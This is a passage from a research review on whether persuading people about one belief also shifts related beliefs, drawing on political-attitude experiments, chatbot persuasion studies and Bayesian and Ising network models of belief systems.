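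Dividing 3 by 5 or 6 gives 0.5 or 0.6, but this is not quite a spillover ratio, because the first effect is a change in people's average estimate and the second is a change in the number of people who answer yes. A small shift in everyone's opinion could lead many undecided people to answer yes, or hardly any. The message also had an obvious, though unstated, practical point.

Persuading people of a belief can also change their intentions. *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions* reports that people who read material supporting such theories were less willing to have a child vaccinated than people who read material opposing them or a control group who read neither. Less willing participants also tended to see vaccines as more dangerous. Mistrust of authorities helped explain the difference from the control group, which makes a general change in outlook plausible.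 However, the experiment didn't randomise mistrust, so it can't show that mistrust caused the reluctance.

### A backfire effect that failed to replicate

A message about one belief might also strengthen a different, unwanted belief. *Misinformation lingers in memory* seemed to show this. The experiment compared a list of myths and facts, an infographic and a frightening message about disease with a control condition, using groups of about 30 people. Immediately afterwards, people who had seen the frightening message believed more strongly that vaccines cause autism than people who had seen either of the other corrections. One possible interpretation is negative spillover, in which fear of measles makes people more afraid of the vaccine.

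Even the original numbers give little support to that reading, because the frightening message differed significantly from the other corrections but not from the control condition. The list of myths and facts contained direct arguments against the autism claim, so it could have produced such a difference by lowering belief. There was stronger evidence that the list itself backfired, since a week later people who had read it believed in the autism link more than the control group did.

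A later experiment repeated these conditions and added one that repeated false claims and labelled them false, which should have been the most likely to backfire. According to The Communication Initiative's *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, the experiment did not reproduce the backfire effects, and the list of myths and facts reduced misconceptions. The results suggest that messages about disease or vaccine myths don't generally strengthen belief in a link between vaccines and autism, though they may do so for some people.

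### Whether people have to notice the connection

If spillover comes from inference, people should change an untargeted belief more when they can see how it depends on the targeted one. This fits *Theory-based explanation as intervention* (Weisman and Markman, 2017), which uses four cases from health education to argue for teaching people why something is true as well as telling them what to do.

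*Using a mental model approach to undercut the effects of exposure* (Jamieson, 2025) applied this idea to the fear that stray DNA in mRNA vaccines could enter a person's own DNA and cause cancer. Explaining how the vaccines work and how cells protect themselves from foreign DNA reduced the fear. This is good evidence that understanding a mechanism helps people reject a claim that depends on misunderstanding it. It is weaker evidence of spillover, because the materials presented the explanation alongside the false claims and so targeted those claims too.

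Pointing out a connection between two beliefs doesn't always make a change in one spread to the other. In *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, a cue linking two issues produced no detectable change in the second. If Wood and colleagues are right about minority influence, noticing the connection can even reduce spillover, because people then realise that their answer would align them with the minority. The two effects are compatible, since seeing that one belief follows from another gives people both a reason to change it and a chance to decide against changing it.

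An experiment could separate these two ideas by randomly varying whether participants learn how the beliefs are connected and whether the argument comes from a source they are happy to agree with. If both ideas are right, explaining the connection should make related beliefs change more when participants welcome the source and less when they don't. An experiment that used only one source, or averaged over both, could easily find no effect of explaining the connection.

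## Experiments on linked political attitudes

Most experiments testing whether an argument about one political issue also changes opinions on others have found little or no effect, and they are the main evidence that spillover is small. Some spillover would be natural to expect because people on the right tend to hold one set of opinions on issues such as income tax and banks, and people on the left another. These opinions tend to go together even though one doesn't logically imply the other.

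### A formal definition

Coppock and Green define dynamic constraint using four variables. A and B are attitudes to two issues. Z is a randomly assigned message that bears on A but not on B. I is the unobserved belief system, the principles or group loyalties that hold a person's attitudes together. Attitudes are dynamically constrained if the message affects them through I. For example, an article about waste on the railways might make someone trust the government less in general, and so want it to run fewer hospitals too.

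This scheme allows five kinds of influence. The message can directly affect the belief system, A, or B; the belief system can affect both attitudes; and A can affect B. Each influence may be present or absent, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible models. If the message changes A and not B, three models fit, and the message doesn't work through the belief system in any of them. If it changes both, 17 models fit, and the message works through the belief system in eight of them. This is why Coppock and Green draw so few conclusions when both attitudes change.

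Under this narrow definition, a direct effect of A on B, with no wider outlook involved, would count as spillover but not as dynamic constraint. The distinction matters little when B doesn't change, because that result is also evidence against a direct effect.

A change in B counts as spillover only if the message affected B through A or the belief system rather than directly. Inferring from a null result that there was no spillover requires assuming that opposite effects didn't cancel out, as the effects along two paths nearly did in the network of vaccine beliefs.

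### Newspaper opinion pieces

For their largest test, Coppock and Green used four opinion pieces from national publications. The pieces argued for libertarian policies on transport funding, income tax, veterans' health care and the regulation of Wall Street, and all four complained about government waste and interference. Each participant read one piece or none, then answered four questions on each of the four issues. Each piece therefore targeted one issue and left the other three untargeted.

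The experiment used two samples of ordinary Americans, from the online services Mechanical Turk and Lucid, and a sample of "elites", made up of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. Converse's essay gives a reason to expect more spillover among elites, who know better which opinions go together. The table gives effects in standard deviations, as in the original article.

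| Sample | People | Average correlation between issues | Effect on target issue | Effect on other issues | Spillover ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −0.09 (−0.24 to 0.05) |
| Elites | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.06 (−0.26 to 0.26) |

Of the 144 estimated effects on untargeted issues, nine were statistically significant, and chance alone should produce about seven. Coppock and Green asked again after ten days and after a month, and found none of the delayed adjustment in untargeted opinions that McGuire's idea of inertia would predict, although some of the effect on the target issues remained.

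The Mechanical Turk result is the most convincing of the three because its interval excludes ratios near the quarter to a half found in the conspiracy experiment. But opinions on the four issues hardly correlated in that sample, so even if every correlation reflected a causal link, we would expect almost no spillover. The result shows that an argument about one issue doesn't change opinions on issues that people don't connect with it.

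Elites' opinions on the issues were correlated, at 0.22, but the evidence on spillover is much weaker for this group. If the whole correlation came from one opinion causing another, the spillover ratio would be about 0.22, which lies inside the elites' interval. Coppock and Green describe the study as able to detect ratios of 0.1 to 0.2. That is roughly right for the two public samples, but the width of the elites' interval implies that the study could reliably detect only ratios above about 0.37 among them. The paper's most surprising claim, that elites lack dynamic constraint, therefore has the least precise evidence.

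### Issues that seem closer together

Coppock and Green also tried issues with a more obvious connection. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. They asked a random half specifically about employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". This wording raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points when they repeated the experiment with 2,954 people.

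Everyone then answered four questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer. In one, they said whether officials with religious objections should have to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples. Answers to these questions correlated with answers to the employer question and with one another at 0.3 to 0.7, so there was substantial static constraint. None of the four answers moved reliably in the expected direction. The only significant change was a small shift in the opposite direction in the repeat study.

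It is doubtful that this experiment changed a belief. A person can think, both before and after the survey, that a devout employer has a better case than other employers. The added words would change that person's answer because they change the question. The person would then have had no change in belief that could affect their views on school prayer.

The third experiment did change a belief. It repeated a study by the political scientists Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, who showed people a graph of American income inequality over time. One version had a vertical axis from 0 to 100, which made the rise look slight, and the other used a narrower range, which made it look steep. The share of people who believed that inequality had increased was 26 percentage points higher with the steep version in the original study and 23 points higher in the repeat. Coppock and Green then looked at how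 strongly people defended the economic system as fair, which fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original study and 0.07 in the repeat. Neither fall was statistically significant.

They count this as more evidence against dynamic constraint, but the results are also compatible with some constraint. Both falls are in the expected direction, and their average, weighted towards the more precise one, is about 0.10 (95% confidence interval for the change roughly −0.21 to 0.01). The effect on the target belief was about half a standard deviation, so the spillover ratio would be about 0.2, ignoring sign, and could be anywhere from zero to 0.4. That range includes no spillover and also much of the range from the conspiracy experiment. Someone who learns that inequality has risen could also reasonably not conclude that the system is unfair, since they may think the rich earned their money.

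Other experiments that Coppock and Green cite mostly found narrow effects too. One, by Kyle Peyton, bears on the idea that spillover comes from a shift in general outlook. It changed people's trust in government but not their support for redistributing income. The exception is a field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which canvassers' doorstep conversations with voters about transgender rights also changed the voters' views on gay rights. But a conversation about prejudice against one group can easily touch on prejudice in general, so the canvassers may have influenced the second opinion directly.

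### Why elites hold consistent opinions

If elites don't adjust one opinion when another changes, something else must explain why their opinions fit together. Coppock and Green suggest that part of the explanation is that party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticize politicians who say something that doesn't fit their side's other positions.

One experiment tested a mild version of this criticism on ordinary survey respondents. They were asked whether they generally preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether they wanted more or less federal spending on education. Between a quarter and a third contradicted themselves, mostly by wanting a smaller government and more spending on education. The survey pointed out the contradiction to a random half of these people and asked them about education again. Everyone then gave their views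 on five other areas, including defence and foreign aid.

Among those who preferred a smaller government, the reminder lowered support for spending in the five areas by 0.17 points in one sample and 0.15 in another, on a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five). The average would fall by about this much if four in five people lowered their answer for one area by a step, for example from "keep about the same" to "decrease". Too few people wanted both a larger government and less education spending to say much about them.

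The experiment shows that people can apply a general principle to several issues when someone holds them to it. But the reminder made it obvious which answers would look consistent, so participants may not have changed their minds. This matters less for politicians, whose public statements are important whatever they privately think. A bigger limitation is that the participants weren't elites. Elites' opinions could line up without any criticism if parties recruit people who already agree with the whole programme, or if new staff learn it as a package.

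### Predicting which attitudes will move

The most favourable evidence for spillover between political issues comes from Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. They ran two experiments, with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans, and surveyed each sample twice. They used the first survey to estimate a network of the sample's attitudes, and used that network to preregister predictions about which attitudes would change, and by how much, if a message changed one of them. In the second survey, people were randomly assigned to read a message meant to change their attitude to terrorism (in the first experiment) or crime (in the second), a message about banking, or no persuasive message.

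The messages changed the targeted attitudes and some untargeted ones. Untargeted attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more, as predicted. However, a network could rank the changes correctly and still overestimate them tenfold, for example by predicting changes of 5 and 2 points when the real ones are 0.5 and 0.2. Brandt told Grossmann that the changes in other attitudes are "not big", because they are secondary effects of persuasion, which usually has a small effect itself.

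These results can be reconciled with the opinion-piece study. Coppock and Green averaged over all 12 untargeted questions for each opinion piece. If one closely linked attitude moved a fifth as much as the target and the other 11 didn't move, the average movement would be less than 2% of the target's, too little to distinguish from zero. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt tested whether the nearest attitudes moved more than the distant ones, which is a better way to find a small effect that reaches only a few beliefs.

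But the finding has another possible explanation. Attitudes that are close in a network tend to be about similar things, so a message about terrorism is more likely to contain something relevant to a nearby attitude, such as one about immigration or the armed forces, than to a distant one. The nearby attitudes would then change more even if no attitude influenced any other. Preregistration doesn't rule this out, because both explanations predict the same pattern.

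Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt also report that the untargeted attitudes generally changed along with the targeted one, and that a statistical analysis attributed the untargeted changes to the targeted change. Coppock and Green decided not to use this kind of analysis. Like the persistence analysis of the Kirk debates, it depends on how far each person's attitude shifted, which was not randomised. Someone who feels more anxious on the day of the second survey may give harsher answers about both crime and terrorism, and the analysis would treat one change as the cause of the other.

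Brandt notes that in his group's simulations, changing one attitude in a network doesn't always change the others, even when they do influence one another, because the unchanged attitudes keep each other stable. If real attitudes behave this way, a null result is weaker evidence against causal links than the scheme of 32 models implies. It would still mean that persuading someone on one issue has little effect on their other attitudes.

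### Telling people that two issues are linked

Keskintürk's essay *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* turns the idea that searching memory for affected beliefs takes effort into a small model. A person has a target belief and a linked belief, each between 0 and 1, and finds it unpleasant when they differ. The person searches only if

λ × (target belief − linked belief)² > c × k

where λ is how much inconsistency bothers them, k is the effort of the search, and c is 1 without a reminder and smaller with one. After a search, the linked belief moves all the way to the target belief.

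Suppose both beliefs start at 0.5, λ is 1 and k is 0.06. A message raises the target belief to 0.7. The discomfort is 0.2² = 0.04, which is less than 0.06, so the linked belief stays at 0.5. A reminder that halves the effort to 0.03 makes the search worthwhile, and the linked belief jumps to 0.7. Without a reminder, a stronger message that raises the target belief to 0.9 produces a discomfort of 0.4² = 0.16, which is more than 0.06, so the linked belief jumps to 0.9.

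Keskintürk tested the reminder with 2,414 Americans in five groups. One group saw the steep inequality graph, and another saw an animation about how hard it is to move up economically in the United States. Two more saw the same material followed by the reminder, a sentence linking the two subjects. The control group saw neither the graph nor the animation. Only the targeted beliefs detectably changed, and *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, a preprint about the experiment, describes those effects as large. In the groups that saw the reminder, the other beliefs moved in the expected direction, but the estimates were very imprecise.

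The experiment was probably too small to be conclusive. Five groups of about 480 people can reliably detect effects as small as about 0.18 standard deviations. If the target belief moved by half a standard deviation, as with the inequality graph in the earlier studies, a ratio of 0.28 would produce an effect of 0.14. Detecting that would take about 800 people per group, and detecting a difference between the groups with and without a reminder would take many more.

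The reminders were also gentle. One said that "some experts suggest" that inequality "may be linked to differences in social mobility". A reader who had just learned that inequality was rising could infer that mobility was falling, but the reminder didn't include that claim. The reminder that worked in the government-spending experiment quoted people's own contradictory answers back to them. Mentioning a connection is clearly a weaker prompt than challenging people to explain themselves, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly.

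In the essay, Keskintürk also reports knowing at least a dozen researchers who have looked for dynamic constraint, usually with mixed or negative results, and says that almost all of them leave such results unpublished. If that is right, published studies make the evidence for spillover look stronger than it is, and the positive ones deserve slightly less weight.

### Whether central attitudes resist change

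Network theories also predict that central attitudes, those with many strong links to others, should be harder to change because linked attitudes hold each other in place. Brandt and Vallabha (2023), in *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, tried to persuade 890 American conservatives in one experiment and 1,305 and 1,293 liberals in two others. They used moral reframing, arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds, such as presenting environmental protection to conservatives as a matter of purity. Nine of the 12 attempts succeeded. The researchers found no evidence that central attitudes were harder to change, whichever method they used to map the belief system.

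*Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change*, another preprint, had more mixed results. People's central attitudes were more stable over time than their peripheral ones. When a message attacked a central attitude, people had more negative thoughts and feelings and rated the arguments as worse. Yet messages changed central attitudes about as much as peripheral ones.

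This counts against the idea that linked attitudes strongly influence one another. If they did, a central attitude's links should have made it harder for the message to change it. Weak links that let one attitude change freely would also limit how much that change affects the others. Central attitudes could be more stable for reasons unrelated to their links, perhaps because people think and talk about them more often.

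The prediction could still be right if neighbouring attitudes take time to exert their pull. A message might change a central attitude at first, and its neighbours might then pull it back over the following weeks. Researchers could test this by asking participants again later and checking whether changes in central attitudes fade faster than changes in less central ones. The 2024 conspiracy experiment doesn't support this explanation, because belief in the focal conspiracy didn't rebound.

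### Whether the messages changed the target too little

Defenders of spillover can argue that most political messages barely change the attitude they target, so any effect on other attitudes would be too small to see. The spillover ratio of 0.28 in the 2024 conspiracy experiment supports this argument. At that ratio, a political message that changes its target by 3 points out of 100 would change an untargeted attitude by 3 × 0.28 = 0.84 points, which is a d of about 0.03 if ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points.

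The table applies the 16/d² rule to three sizes of target effect, keeping the ratio at 0.28 and the standard deviation at 25.

| Effect on target | Effect on untargeted attitude | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.8 points | about 14,200 |
| 9.4 points | 2.6 points | about 1,440 |
| 21.3 points | 6.0 points | about 280 |

Adjusting for earlier answers would reduce all three required sample sizes by the same proportion. Even so, an experiment with a 3-point effect and a few hundred people per group is almost useless for studying spillover, and a null result from it is very weak evidence that spillover didn't occur.

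The strongest evidence against spillover still holds despite this reply. In the Mechanical Turk sample, the opinion pieces moved opinions on their target issues by 0.42 standard deviations, close to the 0.45 that Velez and colleagues cite as the average effect of AI conversations on conspiracy beliefs across nine trials. With a spillover ratio of 0.28, opinions on the untargeted issues would have moved by 0.12, but the confidence interval excludes anything above about 0.04. A likelier reason for the difference is that conspiracy beliefs correlate much more strongly with each other than opinions on railways and banks do. Correlations between beliefs in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, for example, ranged from 0.11 to 0.63, compared with an average of 0.06 for these political issues.

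The reply is more convincing for elites, because the opinion pieces had only about half as much effect on them. It also applies to the inequality experiments, which had larger effects on the target attitude but too few participants to detect a ratio of 0.28.

People who change an opinion after reading one article may be those whose opinions had few connections to begin with. People with tightly linked opinions would resist the article, so they would have no changed belief that could affect their other beliefs. Coppock and Green accept that this is possible and suggest persuading the same people repeatedly, so that nearly everyone changes their mind about something at least once. The inequality graph partly addresses the concern because it changed the answers of about a quarter of the people who saw it, but the concern still applies to the other three quarters.

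Spillover may also occur only when the target belief changes enough. In Keskintürk's model, the linked belief stays the same until the change in the target belief is large, and then it shifts a lot. If people's beliefs work this way, a study whose message changes the target belief only slightly would need a stronger message, not more participants, to find spillover.

### Why chatbots could provide a stronger test

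Conversations with chatbots often change opinions more than static messages do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a static message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The average effect in their experiments was 9.4 points (the middle row of the table above). *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) selected 60 policy positions from these experiments on which the chatbots were especially persuasive, with effects of 10.1 to 21.3 points. The highest are probably overestimates, because choosing the largest results also selects for luck, but even half of 21.3 points would be a large effect for political persuasion.

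The advantage isn't universal. When Velez and colleagues openly tried to change people's minds about universal basic income, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations, no larger than that of the opinion pieces on Mechanical Turk. But in an earlier trial with 1,000 people, the two models from their main experiment changed opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a chatbot argues about one political issue and opinions on a range of others are then measured against a control group. Velez and colleagues came close, because their weekly surveys covered other policies, but the open conversation took place during the final survey, after the weekly ones had ended. They repeated the questions on basic income after the conversation and cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later. Their pilot on social media did ask about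 one related policy, but the estimate was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

The closest test with a language model covers one issue at a time. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), people described an attitude they held strongly and the belief they saw as central to it. The model then produced a factual argument against either that belief or another relevant belief the person hadn't mentioned. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, and the effects lasted at least a week. Arguments against the central belief changed the attitude more, and for longer, than arguments against the other belief.

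This suggests that a change spreads further along connections that people report, which the survey evidence left in doubt. To confirm this, researchers would have to divide each effect on the attitude by the effect on the belief, because an argument that changes the belief more should also change the attitude more. Even then, the result would concern a belief and the attitude it supports, which are usually more closely linked than opinions on two separate policies.

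*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has a design that would adapt well to studying spillover. Participants talked with a chatbot that argued for immigration or against the minimum wage, and control groups heard no political argument. If everyone rated both issues before and after, researchers could measure whether arguments about one issue also changed attitudes toward the other. They could also add issues that are more or less closely related to these two, and register in advance how much they expect each attitude to change.

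Researchers can check that an opinion piece stays on its subject because everyone reads the same text. This is harder with a chatbot because participants can steer the conversation. Someone talking about the minimum wage may bring up immigration, and the chatbot may answer. Researchers could instruct the model to decline to discuss other issues, and have a second model check each reply before the participant sees it. Velez and colleagues did something similar when they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to find forced mentions of basic income, and deleted those that came in a reply's last paragraph. With that safeguard in place, a further group could talk to a chatbot that points out the connection between the two issues and presses people on it, as the spending survey did.

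## One number, several numbers or a network

The 2024 conspiracy experiment found a spillover ratio of roughly a quarter to a half, but quite different models of a person's beliefs can produce a ratio in that range. Writing the models as equations shows what each one predicts and which experiments could distinguish between them.

### Separate numbers for separate beliefs

The smallest model records only the probability p that a person gives to the target belief, A. Evidence changes p through the odds, p ÷ (1 − p):

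new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if A is true, divided by its probability if A is false. Suppose someone is 80% sure of the Kennedy plot, which means odds of 4 to 1, and a chatbot shows them evidence that is four times as likely if Oswald acted alone. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so the new odds are 1 to 1 and the person is 50% sure. The model doesn't include beliefs about Roswell, so it can't predict whether they change.

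One model treats beliefs as a list of independent claims, each with its own probability. Someone who gives the Kennedy plot 60% and Roswell 50% must then give 30% to both being true. If a conversation contains no evidence about Roswell, its likelihood ratio for Roswell is 1 and the spillover ratio is zero. If belief in Roswell falls anyway, the only explanation under this model is that the conversation did contain evidence about Roswell. The Mechanical Turk results for opinion pieces fit this model well, but the conspiracy results don't.

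### One general outlook

Another possibility is that a single outlook drives all the beliefs. According to *An attitude network analysis of post-national citizenship identities*, most research on political attitudes makes this assumption, in which a hidden "-ism" such as conservatism or authoritarianism causes people's answers. The usual equation comes from educational testing, where the hidden quantity is a student's ability. Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, review several versions. One of them, applied to conspiracy theories, is

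P(person believes claim i) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−αᵢ(θ − δᵢ)))

Here exp(y) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power y. θ is the strength of a person's conspiratorial outlook, δᵢ is the value of θ at which a person has a 50% chance of believing claim i, and αᵢ is how sharply that chance changes with θ. Once you know θ, knowing a person's view of Kennedy doesn't help you predict their view of Roswell.

If every α is 1 and a conversation lowers θ from 1 to 0, belief in a claim with a δ of 0 falls from 73% to 50%, while belief in a far-fetched claim with a δ of 3 falls only from 12% to 5%. This could help explain why belief fell more for the conspiracy theories that people already believed than for the ones they doubted. But belief in two claims with the same α and δ would fall by the same amount, so a conversation that changed only the outlook would produce a ratio of 1 for a comparable theory. A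 ratio of a quarter to a half suggests that the conversation also gave people reasons to doubt the focal conspiracy specifically.

A single left–right number is unlikely to describe everyone equally well. *The structure of mass political belief systems* discusses a study in which the sociologists Delia Baldassarri and Amir Goldberg grouped American voters by how their opinions fit together. A third had opinions that followed the usual left–right dimension, so a single number would describe them well. It would describe the other two-thirds badly, because 40% of voters combined right-wing economic views with left-wing social views or the reverse, and 27% had opinions that were only weakly connected.

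Researchers often estimate an outlook, such as general conspiracy belief, by averaging a person's answers. According to the talk abstract in Stockholm University's *Cultural evolution seminar belief system networks*, this discards the links between beliefs. An average also hides opposite changes. If a conversation lowers one belief by ten points and raises another by ten, the average stays the same.

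### How far a consistent person would change the other belief

A Bayesian network represents claims as points and joins them with arrows. Each claim has a probability that depends only on its "parents", the claims whose arrows lead to it, and the probability of any combination is the product of these:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Each x stands for one claim being true or false, and the vertical bar means "given". Researchers have used networks like this to simulate listeners. The networks also provide a benchmark, because they imply how much a consistent person should change a belief that the chatbot didn't target.

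Let p be the person's belief in A before the conversation and p′ their belief afterwards. Their initial belief in an untargeted claim, B, is

P(B) = P(B|A) × p + P(B|not A) × (1 − p)

Suppose the evidence bears on B only through A. It then changes how likely A is, but not how likely B would be if A were true or if A were false. The new belief in B is therefore

P′(B) = P(B|A) × p′ + P(B|not A) × (1 − p′)

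Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

change in B = [P(B|A) − P(B|not A)] × (p′ − p)

and dividing by the change in A gives

spillover ratio = P(B|A) − P(B|not A)

The ratio doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence, so weak and strong arguments about A should give the same ratio. McGuire's swimming example is a special case because only pollution could lead to a ban, which makes the ratio for a consistent student 0.8 − 0 = 0.8.

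Now suppose that A is the Kennedy plot, B is the Roswell craft, and both depend on a shared cause, T, the claim that the government routinely hides major secrets. The person gives T a probability of 0.5. They think A and B would each have a probability of 0.8 if T were true and 0.1 if it were false, and that apart from T the two have nothing to do with each other. The calculation then goes as follows:

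- Belief in A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and belief in B is the same.
- The probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.325.
- P(B|A) is 0.325 ÷ 0.45 = 0.72, and P(B|not A) is (0.45 − 0.325) ÷ 0.55 = 0.23.
- The spillover ratio should therefore be about 0.5.

Evidence against A with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 lowers the odds of A from 0.82 to 0.20, so belief in A falls from 0.45 to 0.17. Belief in B falls half as far, from 0.45 to 0.31. Belief in T falls from 0.50 to 0.30, because a government that didn't cover up Kennedy's murder looks a little less secretive.

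The benchmark depends heavily on how much the shared cause affects the probabilities of A and B. If A and B each had a probability of 0.6 with T and 0.3 without it, belief in each would still start at 0.45, but the ratio would be only 0.09. So people with a small ratio may be consistent but see little connection between the two claims. To find out, researchers could ask people before the conversation how likely B would be if A were true and if A were false, then compare the ratio their answers imply with the observed one.

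A ratio above a person's own benchmark would suggest that the conversation changed belief in B by another route. For example, suppose the chatbot also gives general reasons to doubt that governments can keep secrets, with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 for T. Belief in A then falls to 0.11 and belief in B to 0.22, and the ratio rises to 0.67.

The arrows here show how the person thinks the world works. In networks like the vaccine one, arrows show which belief affects which, so an arrow from general scepticism to a specific belief means that changing the scepticism changes the belief, but not the reverse. In the Kennedy example, the arrow also runs from the general claim to the specific one, yet evidence about the specific claim changes belief in the general one. Two identical drawings can therefore lead to opposite predictions about spillover, depending on what the arrows mean.

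### Direct links that give the same answer

An Ising network has no arrows and needs no shared cause. Physicists devised the Ising model to explain magnetism, in which neighbouring particles tend to point the same way. In the psychological version, neighbouring beliefs tend to agree:

P(x) ∝ exp(Σ τᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

- x is one complete combination of beliefs, in which xᵢ is 1 if the person believes claim i and −1 if they reject it.
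- τᵢ is the person's leaning on claim i apart from its links to other claims. A positive value favours belief.
- wᵢⱼ is the link between claims i and j. A positive link favours the same answer to both, a negative link favours opposite answers, and zero means no link.
- Σ means "add up", over every claim in the first sum and every pair of claims in the second.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn the results into probabilities, divide each by Z, the total over all possible combinations.

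In a network with only Kennedy and Roswell, a leaning (τ) of −0.067 on each and a link of 0.545 between them, the probability of believing both is 0.325, only Kennedy 0.125, only Roswell 0.125, and neither 0.425. These are the same probabilities as in the shared-cause example. An argument against the Kennedy plot that lowers its τ by 0.69 divides the odds of believing in the plot by exp(2 × 0.69), or about 4. Belief in Kennedy again falls to 0.17 and belief in Roswell to 0.31.

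A network of direct links and a single general outlook can therefore produce the same spillover, and not only in this example. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016) show in *Network Psychometrics* that Ising models and certain models with hidden causes give the same probabilities for every pattern of answers. A single hidden cause appears as a network that links every belief to every other. Kistermann and colleagues also treat the two approaches as complementary.

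Neither survey data nor a positive spillover ratio can prove that people have a richly structured network of beliefs. But the data can rule out the explanation that beliefs all reflect one general outlook, if some links between beliefs are missing or have the wrong sign.

### Results that would separate the models

Rival explanations of one event are a good test. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Princess Diana died in an accident, a 30% chance that the government killed her and a 20% chance that business enemies did. If they see evidence against the government theory, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, its probability falls to 10%. The other two must rise, to 65% for the accident and 26% for the business enemies. The spillover ratio from the government theory to the business-enemies theory is −0.29. Belief that somebody murdered her falls from 50% to 35%.

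One general outlook can't reproduce this whole pattern. Both murder theories make the broader claim more likely, so an outlook that encourages belief in one must encourage belief in the other. Refuting the government theory should then weaken belief in the business-enemies theory too. A network with a negative link between the two theories can reproduce the pattern. But the evidence may also make a person doubt cover-ups in general, which would lower belief in both theories and hide the effect of the negative link. A fall in both would therefore not disprove a network.

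A network also predicts that changes get smaller with distance. Epskamp and colleagues work through a chain of three points, with a leaning of −0.1 on each and links of 0.5 between the first and second and between the second and third. Suppose the points are these claims:

- The CIA killed Kennedy.
- Intelligence agencies often murder people who get in their way.
- An intelligence agency killed Princess Diana.

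In this chain, an argument about Kennedy has a spillover ratio of 0.45 for the claim about agencies and 0.21 for the one about Diana. Each further step with a similar link would roughly halve the ratio again. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found a similar pattern when they changed attitudes to terrorism, crime and banking.

Distance alone isn't conclusive, because a general outlook also affects some beliefs more than others. But if a single outlook explains the changes, much the same beliefs should respond most whichever belief the persuader argues about. In a network, the beliefs that respond most should vary with the target, because different targets have different close neighbours. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a conversation about aliens or one about vaccines, then comparing which other theories change most in each group. If beliefs about Roswell changed most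 in the first group and beliefs about genetically modified food changed most in the second, and neither conversation had mentioned those theories, a single outlook could not explain the difference.

A related belief can change even when the target belief doesn't. Students who read a minority's message about gay people in the military, for example, changed their views on gun control but not on the message's topic. The Bayesian benchmark rules this out for evidence that bears on B only through A, since any ratio multiplied by zero change in A gives zero change in B. A two-belief Ising network also rules it out. The chain of three allows it if the message actually acts on the middle claim. Suppose a message about Kennedy mainly persuades someone that intelligence agencies seldom murder people, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 for the middle claim. Suppose also that the person's reluctance to agree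 with the sender is just strong enough to keep their belief in the CIA plot at 42%. Belief in the middle claim then falls from 41% to 18%, and belief in the Diana claim falls from 42% to 31%.

This explanation needs an extra belief and an extra motive, and a network can fit almost any result if it has enough of those. Researchers can test the explanation only if they also measure the middle claim.

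### What simulated belief networks explain

Psychologists have built theories on such networks. In Dalege's (2016) theory, an attitude is a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviour towards something. For example, believing that snakes are dangerous causes fear of snakes. *Theoretical Note* (2025) places this theory in an older family of models in which a mind settles into whichever combination of beliefs best satisfies the links between them.

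Brandt and Sleegers (2021), in *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*, apply the idea to political attitudes and identities, such as being a Democrat. They simulate a dynamic Ising model, in which beliefs change over time in response to one another and to outside influences. The equation for P(x) implies how likely a person is to believe claim i, given their other current beliefs:

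P(xᵢ = 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2(τᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ)))

In the chain of three, someone who accepts both outer claims has an 86% chance of accepting the middle one. The chance is 45% if they accept only one outer claim and 10% if they reject both. Political scientists call the middle case cross-pressure, where a person's commitments conflict and leave them undecided. Brandt and Sleegers report that their model can account for at least six findings from separate lines of research, including cross-pressure, spillover, consistency between attitudes, and the influence of cues from political parties.

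Showing that one mechanism could produce all of these is useful, but the simulations aren't evidence that spillover happens, because Brandt and Sleegers built them on the assumption that attitudes influence one another. The simulations also make a riskier prediction, that denser networks mean more stable attitudes, and Cassario and Brandt found mixed results when they tested it. By their calculation, their studies had at least an 80% chance of detecting the moderate to large effects they had planned for, so small samples alone can't easily explain the mixed results.

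In their 2017 paper on presidential candidates, Dalege and colleagues illustrate why dense networks might resist change. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both consider Donald Trump competent, honest and charismatic. Alice's judgments are strongly linked to each other, while Bob's are weakly linked. When Bob learns of a mistake by Trump, he can lower his opinion of Trump's competence without changing his other judgments. Alice has to dismiss the news or revise her other judgments as well, and the stronger the links, the more likely she is to dismiss it.

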